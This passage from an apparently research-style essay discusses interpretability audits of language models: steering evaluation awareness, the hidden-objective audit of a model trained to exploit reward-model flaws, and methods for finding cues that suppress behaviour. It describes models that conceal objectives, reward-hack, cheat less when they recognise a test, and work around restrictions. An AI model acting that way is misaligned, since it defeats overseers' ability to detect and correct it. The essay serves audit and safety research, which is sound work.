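The effect can go the other way. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, steering a model with about 8 billion parameters towards "deployment" made it safer on a standard set of harmful requests, and steering it towards "evaluation" made it less safe. The attack success rate shifted by 7.5 percentage points each way, while steering in random directions had no effect. Auditors therefore can't assume that a model behaves worse when it doesn't recognise a test.

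A feature's label is also not enough to predict what steering with it will do. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering an open model with sycophancy-related features raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering with scheming-related features. Someone who tried only the scheming features might wrongly conclude that evaluation awareness was specifically connected to scheming.

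### The audit for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find a problem that another team had planted in a language model. The researchers taught the model about flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited flaws that this training had not rewarded it for exploiting, which suggests it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly.

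Four teams investigated the model without knowing about the objective or the training. Three of them, all with access to the model's weights and training data, found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and did not find it.

SAE features helped connect the model's behaviour to its training data. An investigator could take a feature that was active on a suspicious answer, read the training passages that activated it most strongly, and find descriptions of flaws in reward models. Activating examples were useful here because they came from outside the conversations in which the model concealed its objective. The successful teams also searched the training data and experimented with the model's behaviour, so the exercise doesn't show how much the features added. It may also have been easier than a real audit, since most training data won't contain documents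 that explicitly describe a model's hidden objective.

### What auditors can add

| Step | Error it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collect near-miss negatives | Silenced warnings | Writing and checking many close variants |
| Insert cues | Silenced warnings | A run for every cue in every context |
| Remove cues | Hidden behaviour | Making tests resemble ordinary use |
| Run paired prompts | Both | Many repeated runs if the behaviour is rare |
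| Inspect negative weights | Both, by suggesting cues to test | Access to the weights and many false leads |
| Look for cues planted by another team | Both, by measuring how often the audit misses them | Training special models and investigators' time |

Near-miss negatives are useful when auditors don't yet suspect a particular cue. Auditors may need thousands of similar texts to find one that contains a rare suppressor, and they have to check that each inactive text is a case the warning should catch.

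Inserting cues takes little compute if auditors only need to read a feature. Testing 200 cues in 50 activating prompts takes 10,000 short runs. Running 10,000 long coding tasks would cost far more, and peralice tested only one line on Fable 5.2 because of the cost.

Removing cues is harder, because a model can recognise a test from cues that nobody has identified. Anthropic bases some investigations on real internal sessions, but uses them sparingly because too many could fit the audit to one situation. A session that one model produced may also look unnatural to a later model.

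The number of runs auditors need with paired prompts depends heavily on how common the behaviour is. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 34 to 7 per cent, they need about 31 runs with the cue and 31 without. A drop from 57 to 53 per cent takes about 2,400 of each, and a drop from 0.1 to 0.02 per cent takes about 15,000. Finding no difference in a small test is therefore weak evidence that the cue has no effect on a rare behaviour.

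Auditors can use negative weights to find possible suppressors they would not have thought of, even for a feature that stayed inactive throughout the audit. But they still have to choose which inactive features to examine, as the researchers did with Claude's "can't answer" features. They also have to test each possible suppressor on text, because a strong negative weight may only be interference.

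To test auditors, one team can train models whose behaviour depends on secret cues and another team can try to find them. This measures the auditors' skill rather than the safety of the model they will eventually assess. If they find all ten planted cues, their miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Getting that limit below 5 per cent would take 59 successes in a row. Even then, cues that arise by accident could be harder to find than planted ones.

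### Whether activating examples suggest the right cues

Defenders of activating examples can reply that auditors don't need to treat the examples as proof. Auditors can use them to form hypotheses about what a feature represents, then test those hypotheses.

This works well for many silenced warnings. The examples give auditors inputs to insert cues into, and can also shorten the list of cues to test. An auditor who reads the drug-dose feature's examples might test 200 medical cues, probably including prescriptions, instead of 10,000 cues of every kind.

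A shorter list only helps if the suppressor is related to what activates the feature. The line that reduced Fable 5.2's cheating was about a benchmark, which has little to do with how the model cheated, so examples of cheating would not suggest it. An auditor would be more likely to think of it by asking how tests differ from ordinary use. The experiments on image networks also suggest that activating examples are of limited help, since beyond the early layers people mostly couldn't infer what inhibited a feature from the images that excited it.

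Auditors have to look for examples of hidden behaviour outside the test set, such as in records of real use. In Anthropic's internal monitoring, Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. Auditors could start from cases like these, add cues from their tests one at a time, and see which ones stop the behaviour. But they can do this only if the monitoring detects the behaviour.

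A direct test would have two groups of auditors search for the same planted suppressors with the same number of queries, but show activating examples to only one group. If the examples raised the share of suppressors found from 30 to 60 per cent, about 40 suppressors per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The test should include both suppressors related to a feature's topic, such as prescriptions, and unrelated ones, such as a line about benchmarks. Otherwise, success with the first kind could make activating examples look equally useful for finding the second.
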